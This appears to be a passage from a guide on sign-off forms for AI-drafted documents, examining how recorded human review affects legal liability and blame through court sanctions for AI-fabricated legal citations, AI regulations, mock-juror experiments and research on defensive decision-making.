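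In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015), Krieger, Best and Edelman analysed the same opinions, using logistic regression to estimate how several factors together affected employers' odds of winning. Employers were much more likely to win when judges relied uncritically on the presence of such structures.

This research is much better evidence of how judges reasoned than of how many cases they got wrong. It does not prove that the structures misled the judges, because employers with careful procedures may discriminate less and so have deserved to win more often. A judge may also say little about a procedure's quality because the employee's lawyer never attacked it. The sample also leaves out most disputes, which settle without an opinion. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of Edelman's later book, describes her as making the stronger claim that such practices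 appear to prohibit discrimination but do little to change it.

Two 1998 Supreme Court decisions, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, gave employers a defence against some claims of harassment by supervisors. The employer has to show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the opportunities it provided. A written policy with a complaints procedure is the obvious evidence to present first, so the decisions gave employers a good legal reason to have one even if they doubted that anybody would ever complain.

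Few courts have yet had to decide what an organisation must do to review AI output properly. When they do, they will probably look at what other organisations do, so the people who design a widely used sign-off form for AI drafts now may be helping to set the legal standard.

### Leiske v. Kidd

One of the clearest rulings so far comes from Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes. The case concerned the advancement of legal fees, an obligation to pay somebody's legal costs during the litigation. Vice Chancellor Lori Will set out the facts in an order of 1 July, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (2026).

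On 22 January 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers, from the firm Richards, Layton & Finger, filed a brief. Five days later the defendants' lawyers told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The next day the plaintiffs' side admitted in a letter that it had used a generative AI tool to revise the text and had not verified the citations before filing. It attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review and submitted a corrected brief with the letter.

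The correction removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements. The brief still cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the idea that people who manage a company's affairs nearly always have a personal financial stake aligned with it. That idea does not appear in *Perconti*, which concerns the use of company funds for personal benefit. The equivalent in the minister's office would be to change "rose by 14 per cent" to "rose substantially" and send the bus briefing back up.

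The defendants' lawyers wrote again, listing what was still wrong and pointing to similar citation problems in other papers the plaintiffs had filed. On 29 January the plaintiffs' side replied that the authorities were real and supported its arguments. It also said its opponents should have raised the errors privately first, and accused them of seeking a litigation advantage. Will later answered that lawyers have nothing to negotiate when one of them has given a court false citations.

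On 2 February she decided the underlying point in the plaintiffs' favour despite the false citations, which she dealt with separately.

Under the court's Rule 11, a lawyer who presents a document certifies that its legal contentions rest on existing law, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. The signature is therefore an attestation with or without a checklist. Will wrote that the duty of inquiry is "nondelegable", so a lawyer cannot discharge it by relying on a paralegal, let alone an AI program. The same rule makes a firm jointly responsible for violations by its partners and employees, except in exceptional circumstances. Will therefore ordered both the signer, Richard Rollo, and the firm to show why she should not sanction them, with sworn statements due in two weeks.

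She asked them for quite different things. Rollo had to give a timeline of how the AI tool came to be used in the drafting, including who typed the prompts. He had to describe the citation check, the instructions he gave the paralegal, and whether any lawyer had compared the cited text with its source. He also had to explain why the quotation marks were removed without also removing the false propositions, and whether he had personally read the judicial opinions by then.

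The firm had to produce its written AI policies from December 2025 and January 2026, explain how it had communicated them to the people involved, and describe its existing and planned procedures, technical safeguards and training. It also had to show any exceptional circumstances that would excuse it from joint responsibility. Most of the questions to the firm were about its arrangements, whereas Rollo was mostly asked what happened to one brief. Will did not specifically ask how often the firm's lawyers had followed the policy, or how the firm would know.

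The firm and Rollo apologised and asked her not to impose sanctions, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*. Another law firm then asked permission to submit information about what it called inconsistencies in Richards Layton's account, Law360 reported in *Richards Layton Under Fire Amid Bid To Avoid AI Sanctions*.

Will ruled on 13 November. She fined Rollo $2,500, payable personally within 14 days, and did not sanction the firm. InternetUA's *Навчав колег користуватися ШІ, а сам не перевірив його цитати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the ruling, gives her reasons. The firm had introduced rules on generative AI before the incident, restricted unauthorised tools and made training compulsory. More than 200 staff had completed the training by January 2026. The rules required an experienced lawyer to check AI output. Will concluded that the firm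 had taken proper steps to prevent such a violation and that Rollo had not followed its restrictions. In setting the fine, she took into account that he had eventually accepted responsibility and expressed remorse. She did not order a course on the ethics of using AI because he had already taken one.

Rollo is unlikely to have missed the firm's message about AI. Markus Brinsa (2026) notes in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its pilot of the tool in question, Perplexity Enterprise, which the firm had not approved for general use. He had also trained colleagues to use such tools. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief.

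### Did the firm deserve the credit?

The best argument for sparing the firm is that doing so encourages other firms to look for their own mistakes. Suppose a firm has a librarian look up every citation in fifty filings a month. In the first month, the librarian finds six false ones. The firm now has to tell six courts, and any of them may punish it. A firm that never looked would face trouble only over the errors its opponents noticed. If courts treat both firms the same when an error comes out, checking puts a firm at a disadvantage. Credit for safeguards can offset that disadvantage and make checking worthwhile.

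Courts can also fairly distinguish firms that tried to prevent AI misuse from firms that didn't. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, published a ruling in April on AI misconduct by a partner at the firm Burrill Watkins. The firm paid for the AI tool and encouraged its lawyers to use it. It said that it had no reason to know about the partner's errors and had acted swiftly to remedy them. But it could not explain how it had enforced any policy on responsible AI use or how it would prevent a repeat, and the court held this against the firm. Treating Richards Layton the same way would have given managing partners in Delaware reason to think that policies and training are a waste of money.

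The safeguards did not stop the error, but even a good safeguard fails occasionally. If a firm files a thousand briefs a year and one contains invented law, the policy may be working well. The firm can know this only if someone has checked the other 999. The defendants' complaint about other papers in the same case is a reason to doubt that the January brief was the only faulty one.

A more serious objection is that the firm earned credit for measures that would probably not have prevented this error. Training addresses ignorance, but Rollo already taught the subject. The rule that an experienced lawyer must check the output did address the error, but it depended on the same person whose lapse it was meant to catch. An Illinois case has the same weakness. Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a firm of roughly 440 lawyers that had once required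 approval from its IT department and its leadership before anyone used AI in a brief. By the time an error reached the court, the policy only required the lawyer using AI to review its output meticulously. Lead counsel said he did not consider looking at the cases part of his final review. Several of the firm's lawyers, including the one who drafted the brief, had published articles on the dangers of using AI.

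The Illinois firm's earlier policy required someone other than the drafter to act before the work could go ahead, while the later one was only an instruction. An instruction costs less than a second reader, so if a court gives both the same credit, a firm that watches its costs will choose the instruction. The firm will also have a document that makes the next error look like one lawyer's disobedience.

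On balance, some credit for the firm was reasonable. Will demanded sworn accounts, asked about the weeks in question, and took months to decide, so she did not defer in the way that Edelman and her colleagues criticise. But attendance at training measures effort. The case would be a better guide for other firms if the credit had rested on something closer to results, such as a record of the firm checking a sample of its own filings and acting on what it found.

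Other organisations are already drawing advice from the case. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, a law firm's newsletter, interprets the July order as showing how little room there is between sanctions for careless use of AI and liability for refusing to use it. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, recommends checking every citation against its primary source, adopting a firm-wide policy, and adding a sign-off step so that individual lawyers remain accountable. Rollo had signed the brief and his firm had a policy, so only the citation check would have added anything.

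Vendors also sell evidence of review. A news item republished by Xira describes a citation-checking product that produces a PDF for the case file, as a permanent record demonstrating due diligence. The vendor's spokeswoman says that partners mostly rely on associates to check citations and now need verifiable proof, and that the product gives them peace of mind without changing anything they do. The product may well catch false citations, and its report lets reviewers explain why they ignored a warning, which most forms don't. But the vendor's pitch to partners is about the record. If enough firms buy such reports, a court may come to treat a firm without one as careless, much as Edelman's theory would predict.

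### Testing whether a programme exists only on paper

Prosecutors faced this problem long before AI drafts. When the US Justice Department decides whether to charge a company or what settlement terms to accept, it considers the company's compliance programme. If written policies alone earned leniency, companies would have a reason to produce them whether or not they followed them. In its guidance, the department therefore tells prosecutors to find out whether a programme is a "paper program" by asking three questions. Is the programme well designed? Does the company apply it earnestly and in good faith, with enough resources and authority for it to function? Does it work in practice?

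Richards Layton's policy does reasonably well on the first question, because requiring an experienced lawyer to verify AI output targets the right error. The third question is harder for the firm, because the head of its AI subcommittee handed the check to junior staff and the opposing side found the errors. A prosecutor following the guidance would want to know whether the firm had ever tested compliance with the rule and what it had done about earlier lapses.

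Since 2024 the guidance has also covered companies' own use of AI. Its questions include what baseline of human decision-making a company uses to assess its AI, and how the company monitors and enforces accountability for the use of AI. The questions are for criminal investigations of companies and do not bind a judge with a faulty brief or a minister's private office, but anybody can use them. Their weakness is that a company can prepare documents to answer them too. "We review the programme annually" is easy to write, so a useful follow-up question is what a review last changed.

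The department has also had trouble with its own lawyers. Brinsa recounts two findings by its Office of Professional Responsibility. In one, a prosecutor filed a pleading with fabricated quotations from an AI platform, then told the court that he had filed a draft by mistake. In the other, a lawyer uploaded confidential documents to a public AI platform against department policy, and the department detected the first upload without relying on the lawyer to admit it. Breaches of a policy against invented quotations can't be detected that way if the only check is the word of the person who filed them.

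Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation can avoid the restriction by involving a human in the decision, so it has an incentive to keep that involvement to a minimum.

Uber closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. The drivers argued that the decisions were automated. Uber answered that employees on a specialist risk team had looked at each case. A district court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had failed to show that the human involvement was much more than a purely symbolic act. Among other things, Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts.

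The two courts were looking at the same arrangement, but one was satisfied that people took part, while the other wanted to know what they had contributed. The burden of proof also differed. An American employee who claims discrimination generally has to persuade the court that it happened, and the employer's procedure makes that harder. In Amsterdam, Uber had to show that its reviewers did something, and a record that they existed was not enough.

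The Uber ruling applies to decisions about people, so it would not cover the bus briefing. It could cover a benefits office where AI drafts letters refusing claims and an official signs them. If the official signs sixty an hour, a court may still treat the refusals as automated despite the signatures, and the forms would help prove how fast the official signed.

### What AI laws offer for documented review

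Several newer laws deal with AI directly, and some reward organisations for keeping records of the care they took. Legislators have kept revising these laws and their start dates, so an organisation should check the text in force before relying on one.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, gave organisations the most legal credit for paperwork. It required them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination when they used AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. An organisation that followed the Act's requirements, which included a risk management policy and written impact assessments, gained a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care, so the state's attorney general would have to produce evidence that it had not. The Act also gave a defence to an organisation that discovered and cured a violation itself and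 otherwise followed a recognised risk management framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The legislature later postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026.

An organisation could earn the presumption largely by writing the right documents, but to use the defence it had to find something wrong and fix it.

Texas law rewards organisations for finding problems. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, such as developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A defendant can avoid liability if it discovers a violation through its own testing, for example, or through an internal review process while substantially complying with NIST's framework or a similar one. Sign-off forms that record no problems would be of little use here, because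 the defence depends on having discovered the violation.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mostly imposes duties. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A signature doesn't prove that an organisation has done any of this, so evidence about the reviewers and their working conditions would be more relevant. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

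Article 50 of the same Act comes closest to addressing AI drafts. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. If a transport ministry in an EU country put an AI-drafted bus briefing on its website, a completed sign-off form would be the natural way to claim this exemption and leave off the label that warns readers to be careful.

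The article does not specify how thorough the review has to be. If regulators accept twelve quick ticks, readers lose the warning without getting a careful review in return. If regulators ask what the reviewer read and changed, the exemption gives publishers a reason to review properly. A publisher who wants to be safe under either reading should keep the marked-up draft as well as the form.

None of these laws would help the minister's office much if an internal briefing contained a wrong figure, because they mainly concern decisions about people, particular harmful uses, or publication. For most AI drafts, the legal value of a form still comes from older rules on negligence and professional duty, and from the hope that the form will sway a judge.

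### If no later inquiry could see the form

One way to separate that hope from the form's other uses is to ask whether the office would keep the forms if it could still use them internally, but no court, regulator, journalist or parliamentary committee could ever see them or learn that they had existed.

A flat no would suggest that the form is defensive documentation, but most offices would probably keep part of it. The minister's office might well keep item 4, because a tired official at half past five could use a reminder to open the sources. It would drop "I have read the whole briefing", because the official already knows whether they have. It would keep the version number and date, because it would still need to trace errors. It might replace the signature with initials, which would be enough for a colleague to know whom to ask.

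The office would probably also add things to the form. Officials who know that their notes will never appear in court can write "I didn't understand the method in the second evaluation" or "ran out of time for the annex". Either note would be more useful to the next reader than a tick. A cautious lawyer would tell them to leave such notes off the present form because they would look terrible in a lawsuit. If the lawyer's advice conflicts with what the next reader needs, the office can see what it is giving up for legal protection.

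The test is not entirely fair to outsiders, who sometimes have a right to the record. A citizen who loses a benefit because of an AI-drafted letter should be able to find out who approved it, and the organisation's willingness to delete that information doesn't justify deleting it. An item that exists only for outside inquiries can therefore be legitimate, but it should record something an inquiry could use, such as which sources the reviewer opened and what they changed.

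A version of this is easy to try in practice. The four officials could review a few briefings, making notes on a blank sheet of paper that only they will see, and then compare their notes with the twelve items.

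## Ask where blame falls after a signature, and how signers respond

Most errors in AI drafts never reach a court. If a journalist spots the 14 per cent figure in the bus briefing, the minister will want to know by the end of the day who let it through. People will look for the sign-off form first because it has a name on it.

Suppose the official who signed had asked a junior analyst to look up the figures. Four parties would then have contributed to the error. The supplier built the AI system that wrote 14 instead of 4. The department bought the system, set the pace at about forty briefings a week and wrote the form. The analyst did not open the evaluation but reported that the figures were fine, and the official signed.

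Each of them can pass the blame to the next, except the analyst, who comes last. The supplier's contract probably warns that the output may contain mistakes and that the customer must check it. The department can cite item 4, and the official can cite the analyst's email.

The supplier and the department can do more than the analyst to prevent the next error. Either could make wrong figures easier to spot in every briefing, for instance by displaying the source beside each one, whereas the analyst can only be more careful with the next batch. If the department reprimands the analyst and changes nothing else, it is shifting blame, which means moving the consequences of an error to another person or body without making the error less likely.

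### When the signer had little control

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) examined several high-profile accidents with automated systems and their press coverage. She found that responsibility can fall on a person who had limited control over the system's behaviour. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. A form with one name on it can create this effect even if nobody in the department planned it.

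The term fits Wednesday's official well. If the department blames her for the study missing from the cycling briefing, it is holding her responsible for a system that failed to retrieve the study and a procedure that didn't require a search. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* about such arrangements, which give people responsibility for preventing harm without the agency to prevent it.

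Tuesday's official is a worse example of a crumple zone, because she could have opened the bus evaluation in a minute or two. Blaming her is fair, although it lets the supplier and the department off lightly. So a signer may be a crumple zone for one item on a form and simply at fault for another. Which she is depends on what she would have had to do to catch the actual error, and whether anybody had given her the means to do it.

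### The IBSpot.com order

In January 2026, a federal judge in Pennsylvania traced responsibility through a similar chain. Lifetime Well had sued the online retailer IBSpot.com over the sale of its hearing aid. IBSpot.com's lawyer, Yen-Yi Anderson, practised in New York and could not appear before the court without a local colleague. Jeffrey Goldin took that role and swore that he would remain responsible for her filings.

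On 4 November 2025 both lawyers signed a motion to dismiss the case. Judge Kearney (2026) writes in *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSPOT.COM Inc* that his staff found eight citations in the motion that did not support the point made, came from the wrong jurisdiction or included inaccurate quotations.

A law clerk at Anderson's firm, who had graduated that year, had done the research with two AI tools from LexisNexis. Anderson swore that she had asked the clerk to "double confirm" every citation and that the clerk had assured her it was done. Anderson did not look up the cases herself. Goldin, who had no part in the drafting, signed without reading the cases either.

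The firm had a chance to correct the motion. On 18 November the other side pointed out a quotation that did not exist. The same day, the firm's staff caught the clerk using AI in two other cases without disclosing it. Anderson said that the firm, pressed for time, did not connect the two facts. A week later it filed another brief but did not correct the motion.

Anderson questioned the clerk about each citation only when the court demanded an explanation. The clerk supplied a spreadsheet. The firm ran the clerk's explanations through AI detectors, and at least two classed them as entirely AI-generated. Anderson dismissed her. Kearney observed that Anderson, in her response, did not identify any point at which she had examined the cases herself, even after the court's demand.

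Anderson argued that she had not been negligent. She said she could reasonably assume a law school had taught the clerk not to use AI recklessly, and the court had left her three working days, one of them Halloween and another Election Day. Kearney replied that the dispute had begun in July and that whoever signed had the duty to check. He called the decision to fire the clerk instead of correcting the motion "a misallocation of responsibility".

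Kearney fined Anderson $4,000, to be paid from her own money, not the firm's. He did not fine Goldin, because Goldin had accepted responsibility promptly and changed how he worked. Both had to send the ruling and their new AI policies to organisations that could circulate them to other lawyers. Kearney found no fault with the maker of the tools, and wrote in a footnote that the problem was a lack of diligence and supervision.

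So the court put the formal blame back on the people who had signed. But the clerk had already lost her job, and the ruling didn't restore it. She had the least authority over the motion and probably suffered the most for it. An employer can punish a junior within days, based on its own account of what happened, while a court takes months and deals only with people under its authority.

Other judges have divided the penalties differently. Among the cases Kearney lists, one judge fined the lawyer who drafted a faulty brief $3,000 and the co-counsel that signed it $10,000, because the co-counsel had trusted her and skipped its usual checks. Another fined the drafter $3,000 and two supervisors who had not reviewed the motions $1,000 each. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, the Delaware case, the signer paid and his firm did not. Someone about to sign can't tell from these rulings how much of the blame they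 would bear.

### Hood's three kinds of blame avoidance

In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood sorted the ways officials and politicians avoid blame into three types. Presentational strategies are attempts to change how people see the harm, through excuses, counter-arguments or a change of subject. Agency strategies change who is formally responsible, through delegation, reorganisation or partnerships. Policy strategies change procedures so that less can go wrong that could be blamed on a particular person. Following a fixed protocol instead of one's own judgement is a typical example.

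Anderson did some of each. Citing the holidays and the short deadline was presentation. Anderson also distributed responsibility by handing the citation check to the clerk and then treating the failure as the clerk's. The firm later adopted a zero-tolerance policy with immediate dismissal for AI misuse. The policy makes the firm look strict, but it gives clerks who use AI a strong reason to hide it. A partner who doesn't know a draft came from AI is less likely to check it properly.

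In the minister's office, the department might call the bus figure an isolated drafting error, which is a presentational strategy. The form is an agency strategy for the department, because it attaches each briefing to a named official. It is also a policy strategy for the official, because she can say that she followed all twelve steps. When an error comes out, the department will say that she failed to carry out the steps, and she will say that she followed them. Who wins depends largely on the form's wording. "Every figure matches the source cited for it" leaves Tuesday's official open to blame, while "a fair account of the evidence" is vague enough to protect almost anybody.

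Trying to avoid blame can also improve the work. An official who attaches the relevant page of each source only to protect herself still makes it easy for the next reader to notice the 4.

### How mock jurors treated a second reading

Court cases differ in too many ways to show how a recorded procedure affects blame. Experiments can keep the error the same and change only what led up to it. The most useful ones come from radiology, where doctors already work with AI systems that flag abnormal scans.

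Michael Bernstein and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge two invented lawsuits, one involving a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version didn't mention AI, while in the others an AI system had either found the abnormality or missed it too. Some participants also learned how often the system made mistakes.

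The group then varied the radiologist's procedure. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a patient with a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. The radiologist reported no bleeding, and the patient received a blood thinner and then suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times.

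| What participants read about the brain bleed | Experiment | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2025 | 56% |
| AI missed it too | 2025 | 50% |
| AI missed it too, and participants knew how often its "normal" results were wrong | 2025 | about 33% |
| AI found it | 2025 | nearly 75% |
| AI found it, radiologist read the scan once | 2026 | 74.7% (106 of 142) |
| AI found it, radiologist read the scan twice | 2026 | 52.9% (74 of 140) |

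The procedure therefore changed the blame by about 22 percentage points, although the error and the injury were identical. The second reading did not help the patient, but it left the radiologist with roughly as much blame as a colleague working without AI.

The jurors may have been reasonable. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), participants first read that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge ordinary in their profession, and then had to judge whether this one had met that duty. A radiologist who looks twice has arguably taken more care than one who looks once, regardless of the outcome.

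The result suggests that a believable record of a second reading helps a defendant even if that reading finds nothing. But the experiment varied the number of readings and did not test any paperwork, so it does not show that a tick beside "second reading done" is worth 22 points. Participants read as fact that the radiologist had looked twice, whereas in a trial the patient's lawyer would ask for proof. They also did not hear witnesses or argue with other jurors. The design cannot separate the effect of looking twice from that of forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer. In an interview, AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that two readings take longer but lower the legal risk. He says more research is needed on whether such workflows also make diagnoses more accurate.

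Researchers have found a similar penalty for rejecting AI advice about treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested for it with 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Every participant read about a cancer patient harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's recommended dose, which was either standard or unusual.

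When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it. The Americans' average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were 5.45 and 4.74. That gap could just reflect a preference for standard treatment, so it helps to compare doctors who all gave the standard dose. Americans rated them 5.45 if the AI had recommended that dose and 5.03 if it had advised against it. The harm was also the same, so the AI's agreement made the difference. The difference is modest, and a rating of how reasonable a decision seemed is not the same as a verdict.

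Grayson Baird, who worked on the radiology experiments, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have reasons not to disagree with an AI. If they disagree and are wrong, he says, somebody will use it against them.

For AI drafts, the direct equivalent is an official who changes a correct figure to a wrong one. She may well face more blame than a colleague who lets a wrong figure through, because she overruled the system, while the colleague only failed to correct it. The comparison is imperfect because the radiologist ignored a specific warning about a specific patient, and an AI draft rarely comes with a warning about itself. It becomes closer if the office buys software that flags doubtful citations and the official dismisses a flag. Either way, an official who is worried about blame will correct the obvious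 slips and leave the doubtful passages as the AI wrote them, although those are where the minister most needs her judgement.

### Managers who protect themselves

People behave like this even when they don't expect a lawsuit. For *C. Y. A.* (short for "cover your ass"), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They called a decision defensive if a manager, for self-protection, chose an option that was second best for the organisation. Their opening example is a manager who has already decided what to do but hires consultants to have someone else to blame if the decision fails.

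In the survey, managers said that an average of 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. Eighty per cent reported at least one such decision, and 17 per cent said that half or more were defensive. This held at every level of the hierarchy.

Of the examples managers gave, 35 per cent were about avoiding conflict, mostly with peers or subordinates, and 19 per cent were about giving in to pressure from superiors. One manager had offered a job to a weaker internal candidate because superiors wanted it. Another had kept an unsuitable senior colleague to avoid a row, and parts of the service had stalled for sixteen months. Most managers, unlike most doctors, did not see legal consequences as an important reason for such decisions.

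This fits the minister's office rather well. The official who sends back a briefing at half past five annoys the policy team that supplied the files and the colleague who has to assemble the folder, whereas signing it annoys nobody that evening. She would still have this reason to sign even if the office promised her complete legal immunity.

The survey's wording, "a defensive component", lets a manager count decisions in which self-protection played only a small part. The organisation had about 20,000 managers, and each level was meant to pass the invitation to the one below. Artinger and colleagues think that heads who feared embarrassing answers failed to pass it on and that respondents under-reported defensive decisions, which would make 2.5 an underestimate. But managers with a grievance may have been keener to reply. The survey also covered important decisions, so it is not evidence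 of how people sign routine documents.

The survey's most useful finding for anyone designing a form is that managers whose teams dealt with failure more constructively reported fewer defensive decisions. One of the things they rated was whether their team's first response to an error was to look for someone to hold responsible. The correlation was −0.31, so the team's approach goes along with about a tenth of the variation between managers. All the answers came from one questionnaire, and the survey cannot show which causes which. Still, a sign-off form makes it very quick to find the person responsible, and an office that ends its inquiry there will probably get more defensive signatures.

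In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) give a first estimate of the opportunities lost to defensive decisions, 10.8 per cent of annual revenue in the organisation they studied. They also found that leaders who came across as authentic could make up for a lack of psychological safety, the sense that people can admit mistakes without punishment, but made no further difference where people already felt safe.

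### When having to answer for a judgement improves it

Whether a signature makes someone think harder depends on whom they expect to answer to and when they find out. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment and university tuition. Some answered anonymously. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, as conservative, or not at all. Half of all participants wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and half afterwards. The researchers scored how many sides of each issue participants considered in these thoughts and how well they connected them.

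The results supported three predictions. People who knew the other person's views shifted their own towards those views, which takes little effort. People who did not know those views and had not yet committed themselves thought in more complex ways and tried to anticipate objections, which Tetlock and his colleagues call pre-emptive self-criticism. People who had already taken a position spent most of their effort defending it, which the researchers call defensive bolstering.

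An official reviewing the bus briefing is often in the first situation. Everybody knows that the head of the private office wants a signed folder by six o'clock, so she knows before she starts reading that signing is the answer that will please. Once she has signed, any question about the briefing reflects on her, so she has a reason to look for arguments that 14 was a defensible reading of the evaluation. Anderson's claim that her conduct did not amount to negligence looks like bolstering too, though a lawyer facing a penalty has good reason to argue her case whatever she believes.

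Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock drew the conditions together in a 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. Self-critical thinking is most likely when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience

- whose views they do not know,
- that cares about accuracy,
- that asks how they reached their judgement more than how it turned out,
- that is reasonably well informed, and
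- that has a legitimate reason to ask.

Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said accountability helps only when, among other conditions, people respect the audience and feel no pressure to justify what they have said before.

The minister's form meets two of the conditions. The official knows beforehand that she will have to sign, and the minister has the right to ask about a briefing. But the minister only looks for the signature, has not read the evaluation and wants the folder on time.

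The form might seem to meet the condition about process as well, since all twelve items concern what the reviewer did. But ticking "Every figure matches the source cited for it" is very different from explaining to a transport economist why you trusted the figure in paragraph 3. The official knows the question in advance, and the briefing can go ahead only if the box is ticked. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review of this research for managers, points out that the experimental work in favour of judging people on process has its own blind spots. One risk here is that officials judged only on process can learn to go through the required steps without really reviewing the draft.

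Lerner and Tetlock add that accountability helps with errors that come from too little effort or attention, but it does not give people knowledge they lack, however good the audience is. It could have helped with the bus figure but not with the missing cycling study.

### What personal liability needs in order to work

There is still a good case for making signers personally liable. Opening the bus evaluation takes a minute or two, and an official who stood to lose $2,500 over a wrong figure would probably open it. If only the department pays for an error, each official can leave the checking to someone else. In experiments with simulated flight tasks, people who were held accountable for their accuracy also missed fewer of an automated aid's errors.

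Goldin is a small example of liability changing what a signer does. Facing a possible penalty, he took a course on AI, read many recent rulings and made a new agreement with Anderson's firm. The firm must now send him every filing at least 48 hours before the deadline, with the text of every authority cited, and he will certify his review when he files. These are only promises to the court, but they include time to review and access to the sources, which an instruction to be careful would have left out.

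Fines do not deter everyone. Kearney notes that lawyers keep filing false citations despite repeated warnings, and that judges routinely impose fines of $1,000 to $10,000. His list cannot show how many lawyers started checking their citations because of such fines, since judges have nothing to punish in a correct brief. The ongoing false citations therefore do not prove that liability doesn't work.

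Liability can make a signer review a draft properly only if she has the time and competence to do so. If an official signs ten briefings a week and a proper review takes forty minutes, she needs nearly seven hours. If she has only two, the threat of a fine won't make it possible to review them all properly. Competence includes knowing the subject well enough to doubt a sentence that reads well. Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that anyone who oversees an AI system must understand enough to recognise when to step in and have enough control to do it.

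She also needs the power to refuse. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that a formal right to override an AI must also work in practice. Suppose the official declines to sign at half past five, and the head of the private office passes the folder to another of the four, who signs it. She loses some goodwill, and the minister still gets the wrong number.

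If an office imposes liability without these things, signers will find other ways to protect themselves. Some will pass the check to a junior and keep the email as proof. Others will add "subject to verification" to every page, or delay briefings until they are no longer useful. Battini and Decarolis, in *Defensive Administration*, study this last response among public officials, who may do nothing when acting could put them at personal risk. A minister who gets no briefing on bus subsidies won't be misled by a wrong figure in it, but must still decide on the subsidies without it.

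Before attaching a penalty to the form, it is worth asking the four officials when one of them last refused to sign, and what happened to the briefing and to the person who refused.

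## Check whether the review could have happened and whether the records show it

An official who hasn't had time to read a briefing has no reason to reject it except lack of time. So the first step, before studying completed forms, is to work out how long the review they describe would take and compare that with the hours the signers have. This takes a morning and doesn't require accusing anyone.

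### Working out the time

Suppose the minister's forty weekly briefings average 4,800 words and cite ten references each. At 240 words a minute, one briefing takes 20 minutes to read and all forty take 800. Finding a reference, locating the right passage and comparing it with the draft takes about four minutes, so checking all 400 references takes another 1,600 minutes. The total is 2,400 minutes, or 40 hours.

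An official who covers the week alone and has five hours for reviewing can review five of the forty briefings. If she signs all forty forms, at least some of the ticks on the other 35 are false. If all four officials shared the work and had five hours each, they could review twenty.

These figures are rough, but even if the official reads twice as fast and needs only two minutes per reference, the job still takes 20 hours, four times as long as she has. The estimate also leaves out time for searching for missing studies, arguing with the policy team and rereading corrected drafts.

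The calculation can rule out a full review but can't confirm one, because someone with a free hour may spend it on email. It also doesn't show that the official wasted her five hours, since she may have spent them sensibly, on the figures the minister was most likely to repeat in public. But item 1 on every form reads "I have read the whole briefing", so the minister can't tell the five briefings she read from the 35 she didn't.

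### The US Army's missing days

A 2002 US Army War College study found that headquarters required 297 days of training from company commanders, who had 256 days available. Ten years later the Army's inspector general looked at 16 locations and found none where companies could finish all their mandatory training and administrative tasks while preparing for deployment. Wong and Gerras (2015), in *Lying to Ourselves*, cite both findings and ask what the units reported to headquarters.

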